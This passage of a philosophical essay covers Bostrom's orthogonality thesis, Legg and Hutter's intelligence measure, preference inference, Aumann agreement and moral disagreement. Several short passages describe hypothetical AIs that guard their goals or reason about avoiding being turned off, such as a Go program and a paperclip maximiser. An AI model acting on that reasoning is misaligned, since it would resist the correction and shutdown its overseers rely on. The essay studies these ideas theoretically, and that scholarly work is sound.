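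He imagines a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could learn the Ten Commandments and work out that killing everyone would violate them. But this knowledge wouldn't stop it, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments. The objection therefore works only if there are moral truths that nobody can fully understand without caring about them. Bostrom replies that even if there are such truths, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack the ability to understand them. He can accept that this machine would be less intelligent than people in at least one respect, because it could still be very powerful.

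The objection also claims more than objectivists about reasons need to, since they don't have to say that a cleverer Caligula would recognise his reason to stop. And a machine that acted on moral truths might not do what people hope. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if maximising pleasure were the right thing to do. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that acted on this truth might replace us with something that produces it more efficiently.

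### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a claim about planning ability, but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon say this premise concerns machines that surpass people in almost every kind of thinking, presumably including thinking about ethics. The thesis, by contrast, concerns only skill at achieving given goals. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

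Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such machines suppose it might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. The program is dangerous only if it can consider things beyond the game, as a general looks beyond a single battle and may decide to lose it in order to win the war. They ask why a program that can do this couldn't also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

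Häggström replies that skill at achieving goals is enough for both premises. The program can consider whether promises are worth keeping, just as people can. But an intelligent agent also has to reject false claims, and the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, Häggström says, "better" means "wins more games", so the program will reject the claim that keeping promises is better when everything else is equal.

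A machine that understood people would know that they mean something else by "better", so this claim about meaning is hasty, but Häggström doesn't need it. The program could agree that keeping promises is better in the human sense and still have no goal that keeping them would serve, much as Caligula understands his victims' pleas without being moved by them. The line between taking a wider view and questioning the goal isn't arbitrary either. A general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, so her wider view helps her choose the means. Looking beyond the board can help the program win in the same way, but asking whether winning is worthwhile usually can't. A machine could therefore be capable enough to be dangerous and have little use for ethical reflection.

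### Would it question its goals?

But people do sometimes question their goals. Müller and Cannon point out that a person who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up. They expect a greater intellect to be able to do the same.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but thinks it would rarely change them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future.

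In unusual circumstances, the same reasoning could lead a paperclip maximiser to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds, but if the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

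*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases of this sort to distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis. The strong version holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in every environment. The weak version holds only that, for almost any such pair, there is some environment where the two can be combined. The kidnapping is a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak one.

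The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

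We also can't conclude much from this answer about agents with less orderly goals. Bostrom notes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their goals are. People also have many conflicting goals, and may revise one because of another. A machine with similarly unclear or conflicting goals might change them considerably as it became more intelligent. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts the messiness of human motives among four challenges to Bostrom's approach, but judges the criticisms "far from conclusive".

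Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of an agent's goals as following a path while the agent reflects. If Bostrom is right, the path could end at almost any goal. If every intelligent agent discovers moral truths and acts on them, all paths end at the same goals. There could also be several end points, in which case reflection would rule out many goals but leave more than one.

### Scoring an agent across many goals

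If competence can vary independently of goals, we might be able to measure it without knowing what an agent wants. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent can show intelligence only by pursuing some goal, but Legg and Hutter didn't want to favour any particular one, so they assume that each environment sends the agent a reward, a number for how well it is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, she does best by always guessing one head, which is right half the time, but an intelligent player would change her guess if she noticed that the coins were biased. Other environments could reward an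 agent for solving a puzzle or winning a game, so testing it in many environments tests it on many goals.

An agent's score is in effect a weighted average of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*<sub>ν</sub> *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, as before, and ν is an environment that a computer program can describe. *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w*<sub>ν</sub> is the environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments. The usual weight is 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, where *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much.

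The choice of weights can determine which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments. Anna scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0.3 in a maze, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the coin game has a weight of three quarters, Anna's total is 0.75 and Ben's is 0.575. If the maze has that weight instead, Anna gets 0.45 and Ben 0.725.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a suitable choice of programming language can bring almost any agent close to the highest possible score, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. For example, an environment might give an agent full reward for as long as it does nothing, and no reward ever again once it acts. If nearly all the weight goes to this environment, an agent that does nothing will score close to the maximum. AIXI gets the highest possible score under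 its own weighting, but it scores close to zero if nearly all the weight goes to an environment that permanently punishes its first move.

Leike and Hutter consider such weightings unnatural but know of no successful way to pick out a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simple environments, which is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

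The weights may not matter if one agent does better than another almost everywhere. A more serious problem for the separate-measurement claim is that the score measures competence only in agents that want the reward. Leike and Hutter point out that building an agent that minimises reward is as hard as building one that maximises it, since replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns one task into the other. The agent that minimises reward gets the lowest possible score, although it is as skilful as the agent with the highest. To recognise its skill, the examiner would have to know what it was trying to do.

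### The man who always picks tea

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about planners and reward functions shows that watching an agent can't supply this knowledge. Consider a man who always picks tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three descriptions fit him:

| Description | Value of tea to him | Value of coffee to him | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink he values more |
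| Perverse lover of coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink he values less |
| Creature of reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever he values |

Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because the observer would see only more cups of tea, and all three descriptions would still fit. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either, because "take the drink with the lower value" is about as short as "take the drink with the higher value."

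Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person would be longer than any of these, because it would have to include the mistakes a real tea drinker makes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to cover how strong this effect is in her case, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer who always preferred the shortest account would therefore probably choose one that was badly wrong.

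The mistake could matter to someone acting on the man's behalf. Suppose a host must order for him, and the drink he prefers is worth 1 to him and the other 0. If the host orders tea and the man prefers coffee, the man loses 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to a half whichever drink he prefers, and no method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that an observer who knows nothing about someone's goals can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one, whatever she does.

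In practice, nobody would think the man was a perverse lover of coffee. People routinely judge what others want and how rational they are, and they often reach the same judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share the assumptions that can't be learned from observation.

A scientist who could look inside the man's head would have more evidence than his behaviour alone, but she would still need some assumptions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looks for a pattern in a language model's internal activity that goes with misaligned answers. It finds the pattern by comparing aligned and misaligned answers, so someone first has to decide which answers are misaligned. Similarly, a scientist who found one pattern in the man's brain for tea and another for coffee would still need a way to tell which pattern was liking.

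### Interpretive charity

Donald Davidson, who helped to devise the money pump, discussed a similar problem about language in the 1970s. Suppose a stranger speaks an unknown language and says the same sentence whenever it rains. He has a true belief about the weather if the sentence means "It is raining", but a false one every time if it means "It is dry". An interpreter could work out what he means if she knew what he believes, or the reverse, but she starts without knowing either.

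Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should understand the stranger so that his beliefs are mostly true and consistent by her own standards. When we apply the principle to choices, we assume that people usually take what they want and want things we can understand. We then count the man who always picks tea as someone who likes tea and chooses rationally.

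Armstrong and Mindermann treat all three descriptions of the man as possible, and think we need assumptions to choose between them. Davidson thought charity was a condition of having beliefs at all. If no interpretation could make the stranger mostly right and consistent, we would have no grounds for saying he believed anything. On a similar view of desire, the perverse coffee lover isn't a real possibility, because a desire that never led him towards coffee in any way wouldn't be a desire for coffee. This resembles Anscombe's doubt about the man who says he wants a saucer of mud.

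That seems plausible about someone who defeats his own desires every time, but it doesn't help much with ordinary failures. If a woman says she wants to give up smoking but smokes every day, she may be weak-willed, or her desire to smoke may be stronger than she admits. The principle of charity could support either reading, because the first makes what she says about herself true and the second makes her actions rational.

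The principle of charity also doesn't show that competence and goals can be measured separately. An interpreter judges the tea drinker rational partly because she supposes that he wants tea, so she doesn't establish his rationality before asking what he wants. But the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because two things can vary independently even if they can't be measured separately. For example, a rectangle's length and width can vary independently, although nobody can work out either of them from its area alone.

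If Bostrom is right, however, the principle of charity could mislead us about some possible agents. An interpreter who assumed that a machine wanted roughly what people want would probably interpret a paperclip maximiser's first odd choices as mistakes.

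## How factual disagreements are settled, and whether values can be treated the same way

Jane and Eric can tell each other their beliefs and goals instead of guessing them from what the other orders. If each says honestly how likely they think it is that fish feel pain and how much the pain would matter, we can work out which of their differences evidence could remove.

Suppose a salmon dinner is worth 2 to both Jane and Eric, and its expected disutility is 10 times the weight they give to fish pain times their credence that fish feel pain. A weight of 0 means the pain doesn't matter. As in Eric's choice between salmon and lentils, they compare expected utilities, so each will eat the salmon if the expected disutility is below 2. Both give fish pain a weight of 0.5. Jane's credence is 0.8, so her expected disutility is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, and she abstains. Eric's credence is 0.2, so his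 is 1, and he eats the salmon.

An experiment then produces a result that both consider 16 times as likely if fish feel pain as if they don't. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, each should multiply their odds by 16. Eric's odds rise from 1:4 to 16:4, a credence of 0.8. Jane's rise from 4:1 to 64:1, a credence of about 0.98, and both now abstain.

But suppose Eric had given fish pain a weight of only 0.1. Then the pain would count for at most 1 against eating salmon, and he would keep eating it even if he were certain that fish feel pain.

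| | Weight | Cost before the experiment | Cost after it | Cost if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 0.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Eric | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Eric, if he cares less | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

For anyone with a weight below 0.2, no evidence about fish will raise the cost to 2. An onlooker couldn't tell from Eric's order before the experiment which weight he had, but can tell afterwards, because he changes his order only if his weight is 0.5.

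### Learning from each other's opinions

Jane and Eric may not need a new experiment to agree about the biology, because each can treat the other's opinion as evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must have equal credences in a claim if two conditions hold. First, they have the same priors, which are the credences they would have without their private evidence. Second, their present credences in the claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

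One of Aumann's examples is about a coin of unknown bias. Suppose Jane and Eric start by thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Jane gets heads, so her credence that the next toss will land heads is 2/3. Eric gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Inferring what the other saw is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, since a credence of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They may then have to exchange revised figures several times, but Aumann's result implies that they will continue until the figures match.

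In the proof, *K* is everything that is common knowledge between Jane and Eric. Several pieces of private evidence that Jane might have are compatible with *K*. Her credence in the claim must be the same in all these cases, say *q*, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. Her prior credence in the claim given *K* is an average over the cases, so it is also *q*. By the same reasoning, if Eric's credence is *r*, his prior credence given *K* is *r*. They have the same prior, so *q* = *r*.

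Jane and Eric can know each other's credences and still disagree. Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and each of them forms a credence that it is either the 1 or the 4. Jane learns only whether the card is in the lower or the higher pair, and Eric learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Jane knows that it is the 1 or the 2, so her credence is 1/2. Eric knows only that it isn't the 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. But Eric can't be sure that Jane knows his, because if the card were the 3, she would think it might be the 4, in which case his credence would be 1. They agree once they announce their credences. Eric says 1/3, which rules out the 4. If the card were the 3, Jane would now say 0. She says 1/2, so Eric concludes that it is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

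The assumption of equal priors is the most contentious. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann remarks that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's argument, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. But he doesn't think this is conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

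### Different starting points

People with different priors can still come to agree if they share enough evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard theorem about this in 1962. It applies to two people who watch the same endless series of observations and revise their credences by Bayes's theorem. Their initial credences may be very different, but they must agree about which events have a probability of zero. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of separate possibilities can be added up even when there is an infinite list of them. Under these conditions, each person will be certain that the two people's credences about every future event will eventually become close and stay close. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) writes, "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

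QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates the process with a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. A sceptic starts with a credence of about 0.11 that the next toss will be heads, and an optimist with about 0.89. After 600 tosses, their credences about the next toss differ by only about 0.01. They disagree more about some long-run predictions, but even their largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

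The condition about probabilities of zero rules out dogmatists. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 30 per cent of the time and another is certain that it does so 70 per cent of the time, no series of tosses will change either person's mind.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people will move closer together after a limited amount of evidence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example in which two election experts move apart after learning the same fact, though neither makes a mistake. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to another. The first expert gives the four candidates chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4 of winning the general election, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. So the first party's chance of winning is 5/12 for the first expert and 7/12 for the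 second. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert thinks candidate 1 is weaker than candidate 2, so he lowers the first party's chance to 1/3. The second thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of the four, so he raises it to 2/3.

Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence moves two people who already disagree further apart in this way exactly when the one with the higher credence in the claim thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true, and the other thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. Jane and Eric moved closer together because both thought the experimental result was 16 times more likely if fish feel pain than if they don't. If Eric had thought the result slightly more likely if fish don't feel pain, it would have made him more doubtful that they do. So factual disagreements don't always end, even among ideal reasoners, but the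 theorems describe conditions under which evidence ends them.

### Why goals do not merge

Neither theorem has a counterpart for final goals. In Aumann's theorem, Eric's opinion is useful to Jane because it reveals evidence she lacks. If he tells her he gives fish pain a weight of 0.1, she learns something about Eric, but the calculation gives her no reason to change her own weight. In expected utility theory, new evidence changes the probabilities of outcomes but not their utilities. We could assume that two people started with the same final goals, as Aumann assumes they started with the same priors, but that would assume away the disagreement.

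The other theorem works because each person's credences make some observations more surprising than others, and people correct their credences when they are surprised. A final goal doesn't make any observation surprising. Wanting fish not to suffer doesn't imply expecting that they won't, so learning that they do can't show that the goal was wrong.

Better information may even bring people with opposed goals into conflict. Suppose a doctor who wants to save a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill him have two unlabelled bottles, one of medicine and one of poison. If neither can tell which is which, they have no reason to choose different bottles. Once both learn which is which, they agree about the facts but choose different bottles.

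Experience can change final goals in other ways. Eric might visit a fish farm and come away caring more about fish, or less. Bayes's theorem determines how much the experiment should have raised his credence, but it doesn't make either change in his goals a correction.

### Moral claims as hypotheses

A moral realist can answer that the calculation describes Eric's weight wrongly. On her view, 0.5 and 0.1 are competing hypotheses about how much fish pain really matters, and he can have credences in them. Suppose he thinks they are equally likely. The average weight is then 0.3, assuming both weights measure the pain on the same scale. If his credence that fish feel pain is 0.8, the pain counts against the salmon by 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so he doesn't order it. Evidence for either hypothesis could then change what he orders.

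This works for someone who, like Worsnip's Ben, wants to avoid wrongdoing and needs to find out what is wrong, but not for a Caligula who believes his victims' pain matters enormously but doesn't care about it. So even if people's moral beliefs converged, their final goals would converge too only if everyone wanted to act on those beliefs.

The realist also has to say what could count as evidence for a moral hypothesis. In 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared a physicist with someone who sees children set fire to a cat. The physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and takes it as evidence of a proton, because the proton helps to explain the trail. The onlooker judges that the children are doing something wrong. Harman thinks we can explain that judgement by the fire, the cat and the onlooker's psychology, without appealing to a fact that burning cats is wrong. If he is right, the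 onlooker would have made the same judgement even if there were no such fact, so the judgement would leave the odds on the moral hypothesis unchanged, whereas the fish experiment multiplied the odds on its hypothesis by 16.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do help to explain what we observe. For example, Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and if he hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have done it. Harman could say that Hitler's hatred and ambition already explain his actions, and that calling those traits depraved adds a moral judgment without identifying another cause. Sturgeon answers that depravity may consist of such traits, much as a liquid's temperature consists of the motion of its molecules. This answer relies on a moral view, but a physicist also relies on a theory when she identifies a vapor trail as a proton's.

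That is a fair reply to a general doubt about moral evidence, but it doesn't help Jane and Eric much. They can agree that burning cats is wrong and that cruelty explains why people do it. To choose between weights of 0.5 and 0.1, they need evidence that would be more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and it is hard to say what that would be. They could consult their judgements about other cases, but if those judgements come from how each of them grew up, Harman's objection applies to those judgements too.

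J. L. Mackie used differences in upbringing to argue against moral facts. He thought, for instance, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there could be a moral fact about monogamy even if this explanation is correct. Mackie's explanation may still weaken the case for moral realism, because if upbringing also explains why people agree as much as they do, realists can't use that agreement as evidence.

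Disagreement alone proves even less. Enoch (2008) points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that our disagreement with the ancient Greeks, who believed slavery was permissible, doesn't show that there is no moral truth about slavery, because they may have been mistaken. We would also have to assume that neither they nor we are mistaken, and nobody has reason to accept this unless they already doubt moral realism.

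The philosopher Crispin Wright suggested a test for how closely a subject resembles an ordinary factual one. A subject has "cognitive command" if, apart from cases of vagueness and the like, people can disagree about it only when someone lacks relevant information or has reasoned badly. Davis argues in *An Alternative to Relativism* that morality may fail this test without being relative. On this view, two people could know everything relevant and reason perfectly, yet disagree, and at least one of them would still be wrong. Moral truth would depend partly on human responses and on norms for making moral claims, and flawless reasoners could apply those norms differently. If Davis is right, moral claims can be true or false even when evidence can't settle a dispute about them, and Eric could be wrong without having overlooked anything.

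### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their desires or other attitudes can't all be satisfied. Jane wants the canteen to stop serving salmon and Eric wants it to continue, so they disagree in attitude even if they agree about every fact. The two kinds often occur together. In the first version of the example, Jane and Eric disagreed about what to eat only because they disagreed about the biology, so the experiment resolved both disagreements.

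Non-cognitivists think that moral disagreement is basically disagreement in attitude. This has an advantage over the simple view that "eating fish is wrong" means "I disapprove of eating fish". If Jane says that eating fish is wrong and Eric says it isn't, then on the simple view both could be telling the truth about themselves, so they wouldn't be disagreeing. If they are expressing opposed attitudes, we can see why they argue.

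A thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth supports Stevenson's view. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised it to challenge the realist Richard Boyd, who thinks a moral word refers to whatever property regulates how people use it, as "water" refers to the liquid that regulates our use of that word. They imagined a planet whose inhabitants speak a language like English and use "right" to guide their actions, as we do. Suppose our use of "right" is regulated by what produces the most happiness, and theirs by certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the word refers to different properties on the two planets. If we call a lie right because it makes everyone happier, and they say it isn't right, both statements could be true. Yet we seem to disagree with them, whereas if they used "water" for some other liquid, we would think they had a different word.

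Realists can reply by adopting another theory of reference, on which "right" refers to the same property on both planets because it plays the same part in people's decisions. They can also say that we and the inhabitants are really arguing about what the word "should" refer to, but the same puzzle may then arise for "should". Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit suggest that realists can accept that the attitudes clash, since people who believe that something is wrong usually also oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this last reply, the realist's own theory no longer explains why the dispute seems genuine.

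The thought experiment gives some support to non-cognitivism as an account of moral disagreement. But people whose attitudes clash may also have beliefs about what is right, so the experiment doesn't show that nobody in such a disagreement is mistaken. If they have no such beliefs, the clash alone doesn't show that either side has made an error.

### The man who expects reversals

Evidence settles factual disputes only among people who draw similar conclusions from it. This qualifies the contrast drawn so far between facts, which people can settle with evidence, and final goals, which they can't. Suppose Leo expects the future to reverse the past. When Jane watches the coin of unknown bias, her credence that the next toss will be heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. Leo's is the number of *tails* so far plus one, divided by the same total.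 After eight heads in a row, her credence in another head is 9/10 and his is 1/10.

Leo can be coherent. His credences in heads and tails add up to 1, he revises them by Bayes's theorem, and nobody could sell him a set of bets that was certain to lose money. Suppose the coin has two heads. After 98 tosses, Jane's credence in another head is 99/100 and his is 1/100. If she points out that he has been wrong nearly every time, he replies that so many failures make him confident he will be right next time.

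Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to Jane and Leo, because they disagree about what is possible. Leo always thinks that whichever side has come up less often is more likely to come up next, so he is certain that the proportion of heads will approach one half in the long run. Jane thinks every bias of the coin is equally likely, so she gives zero probability to the proportion approaching exactly one half.

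Most people would call Leo irrational, even though his beliefs are coherent. They must mean that his evidence supports the opposite of what he believes, which is a claim about substantive rationality. Hume saw the difficulty when he argued that no reasoning can prove that the future will resemble the past. A Humean who calls Leo irrational but Parfit's hedonist only strange needs to explain why beliefs have to meet a standard beyond coherence when goals don't.

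She could point out that Leo has failed by his own standard, since he wants to predict the coin correctly and admits that he has usually been wrong. The hedonist admits no failure. This difference is real, but it doesn't make Leo irrational, because a sensible forecaster can also have a run of bad luck. Leo's fault is treating past failures as a reason to expect success, and he doesn't accept that this is a fault.

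The Humean could instead be consistent by refusing to call Leo irrational. Some Bayesians think that any coherent starting point is permissible. But then factual disputes, like disputes about final goals, would depend on where people start, and she could no longer say that evidence settles them among all rational people.

### The parity argument

Terence Cuneo uses this kind of comparison to defend moral realism in *The Normative Web* (2007). Philosophers who doubt moral facts often say that such facts would be very odd, because they would give people reasons regardless of what those people want. But reasons for belief seem to work the same way, as the case of the husband with strong evidence of his wife's affair suggests. If this oddness rules out moral facts, it should also rule out facts about what anyone has reason to believe. Nobody would then have reason to believe the argument against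 moral facts. Cuneo concludes that there are facts about reasons for belief, and that the argument against moral facts therefore fails.

Jackson reached a similar conclusion in 1999, arguing that the usual arguments for non-cognitivism about morality support non-cognitivism about rational belief equally well. He thought that if it were never a fact that a belief was rational, it would never be a fact that anyone believed anything, because having beliefs at all requires some degree of rationality. That last claim resembles Davidson's view about charity, and a non-cognitivist can dispute it.

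Parfit objected that if there are no truths about what it is rational to believe, then it can't be rational to believe non-cognitivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this argument doubtful. Non-cognitivism is a theory about what people do when they call a belief rational. It doesn't imply that no belief deserves to be called rational, and a non-cognitivist can still call her own beliefs rational while thinking that doing so expresses an attitude.

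Sceptics who use moral disagreement to deny moral knowledge face a version of the same problem. They need a principle about when disagreement undermines knowledge, and philosophers disagree about such principles. If disagreement undermines moral beliefs, it may also undermine belief in the principle. The sceptic would then have no justification for relying on the principle, even if it is true.

Justin Clarke-Doane compares morality with mathematics. Nobody observes numbers or sets, and mathematicians disagree about some basic axioms. If these features count against moral truth, they seem to count against mathematical truth too. But this may not trouble the sceptic, because philosophers such as Hartry Field have argued that there are no mathematical objects. Mathematicians can also settle some disagreements in a way that Jane and Eric can't. Euclid's geometry and its rivals contradict each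 other if they describe the same space, but as pure mathematics each can be true of its own kind of space. If Jane and Eric agreed that each was right by the standards of a different morality, they would still have to decide whether the canteen should serve salmon.

Critics of the parity argument look for differences between morality and the subjects that the argument's defenders compare it with. William Alston suggested that philosophers who argue about when a belief is "justified" may mean different things by the word. This explanation seems less plausible for moral disputes. In the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, the planet's inhabitants still seem to disagree with us even if their moral words refer to something else.

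Another possible difference is that Street's evolutionary challenge to realism about values less clearly threatens our standards of evidence. An ancestor who reasoned like Leo would have expected berries that had always made him ill to be harmless next time, and he would probably have left fewer descendants. So selection may have favoured learning from experience because it led to true beliefs. This helps explain why we have good habits of inference, but someone who thinks learning from experience is merely useful can accept the explanation without accepting that there are independent facts about reasons for belief.

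The parity argument is strongest against people who accept a standard beyond coherence for beliefs but reject any such standard for goals on principle, without explaining the difference. It doesn't show which goals are irrational. Someone could agree that Leo ignores reasons for belief and that there are reasons for goals too, and still think Eric's weight of 0.1 is reasonable.

### Disagreement between equals

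If moral claims are hypotheses, then the fact that competent people reject them may be evidence against them. In *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) describes friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that everyone owes $35, and another, who has been just as good at mental arithmetic for twenty years, says $40. It seems that neither should keep believing their own figure until they have checked. The case supports conciliationism, the view that people should suspend belief, or at least become less confident, when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to get the answer right.

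Sarah McGrath applied this idea to morality in 2008. She argued that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are wrong than that you are. Many people are in this position about controversial moral questions, including whether it is wrong to eat meat. If McGrath is right, Jane may not know that it is wrong to eat farmed fish, even if it is. For the argument to apply, the two sides only have to be equally well placed; neither has to be fully informed or reason perfectly.

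The argument doesn't cast doubt on every moral claim. Nearly everyone who has thought about it agrees that pain is bad, and McGrath wouldn't count the few dissenters as peers on that question. Similarly, if nineteen of twenty equally capable friends calculated $35, the one who calculated $40 would be the most likely to have made a mistake. Cosker-Rowland considers opinion substantially divided if each side holds roughly 40 to 60 percent. Some of the most debated moral questions may fall outside that range, because there is evidence that a clear majority of experts agree on several of them.

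Moral peers are also hard to identify. The friends at the restaurant can check each other's old sums with a calculator, but Jane has no such check on Eric's record in ethics. She can count how often he agreed with her about other moral questions, but that measures his reliability only if she was right. If she judges him unreliable merely because they disagree about fish, she will never have to take an opponent seriously. But if she may not use any of her own moral views to judge him, she may have to treat anyone intelligent and well informed as her peer.

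Kieran Setiya uses the second problem to argue against conciliationism in ethics. He imagines a community of people who are as intelligent as we are and share all our non-moral beliefs, but who think we should brutally kill innocent people to entertain the majority. Conciliationism seems to require us to become less sure that this is wrong. Setiya thinks we should condemn these people, however many of them there are. McGrath can reply that a person's views on easy questions are evidence of how reliable she is on hard ones, so people with such views aren't our peers. That seems right, but it means we use our own moral judgements to decide whose disagreement counts. This reply also doesn't solve Jane's problem about Eric, since he agrees with her about nearly everything except how much fish pain matters.

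Others argue that people should work out moral questions for themselves, because someone who merely adopts an expert's opinion won't understand why an action is wrong. Cosker-Rowland answers that conciliationism only requires Jane to become less confident in her own opinion, not to adopt Eric's, and that becoming less confident may be a first step towards understanding the question better.

Defenders of a "steadfast" view think people may often keep their beliefs when peers disagree. They can cite Nielsen and Stewart's result, because if two people can reason faultlessly from the same evidence and still disagree, Eric's disagreement needn't be a sign that Jane has made a mistake. The bill is different because only one total can be correct, and anyone who adds properly will find it. Whether disagreement undermines Jane's moral belief therefore depends partly on whether careful reasoning about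 ethics leads to one answer, as arithmetic does.

Suppose conciliationism is correct and Jane and Eric both become unsure whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.1. If they give each an equal credence, the average is 0.3. After the experiment, the salmon's pain counts for about 2.95 in Jane's decision and 2.4 in Eric's, so neither eats it. Greater doubt about morality would therefore change Eric's order but not Jane's. This reasoning applies only if their weights are beliefs about how much the pain matters. If Eric's weight just reflects how much he cares, Jane's disagreement doesn't undermine any belief of his, and he can order the salmon without claiming to know anything that she denies.

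## Whether information and reflection would end moral disagreement

Jane's disagreement may give Eric no reason to care more about fish pain. But he may never have thought hard about fish farming, and he might care more if he learned everything relevant and reflected on it. Some philosophers propose that a person's values are rational if the person would still hold them after learning and reflecting in this way. Humeans can welcome this proposal, because it would let them criticise some final goals without naming any that people ought to have. If everyone who reflected in this way ended up with the same values, reflection would settle moral disagreements too.

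### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed a detailed version of the proposal in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings to mind all the available information that could affect her desire, as vividly as she can and at suitable moments, such as when she is thinking about the thing she wants. The information must come from the science of her day or from other public evidence. Nobody may praise her, reward her or use loaded language, because Brandt wanted any change in her desires to come from the facts alone.

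Brandt based the procedure on the psychology of conditioning. He thought people acquire many desires and aversions by association, and can lose them by repeatedly thinking of facts that don't fit the association. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was two, and she has disliked dogs ever since. Brandt would call her dislike irrational if it would fade once she repeatedly reminded herself of the friendly dogs she has met. He thought desires could also be irrational because they came from false beliefs, attitudes people picked up from their culture, or childhood hardship. A man who grew up poor, for example, may want far more money than he would ever enjoy spending.

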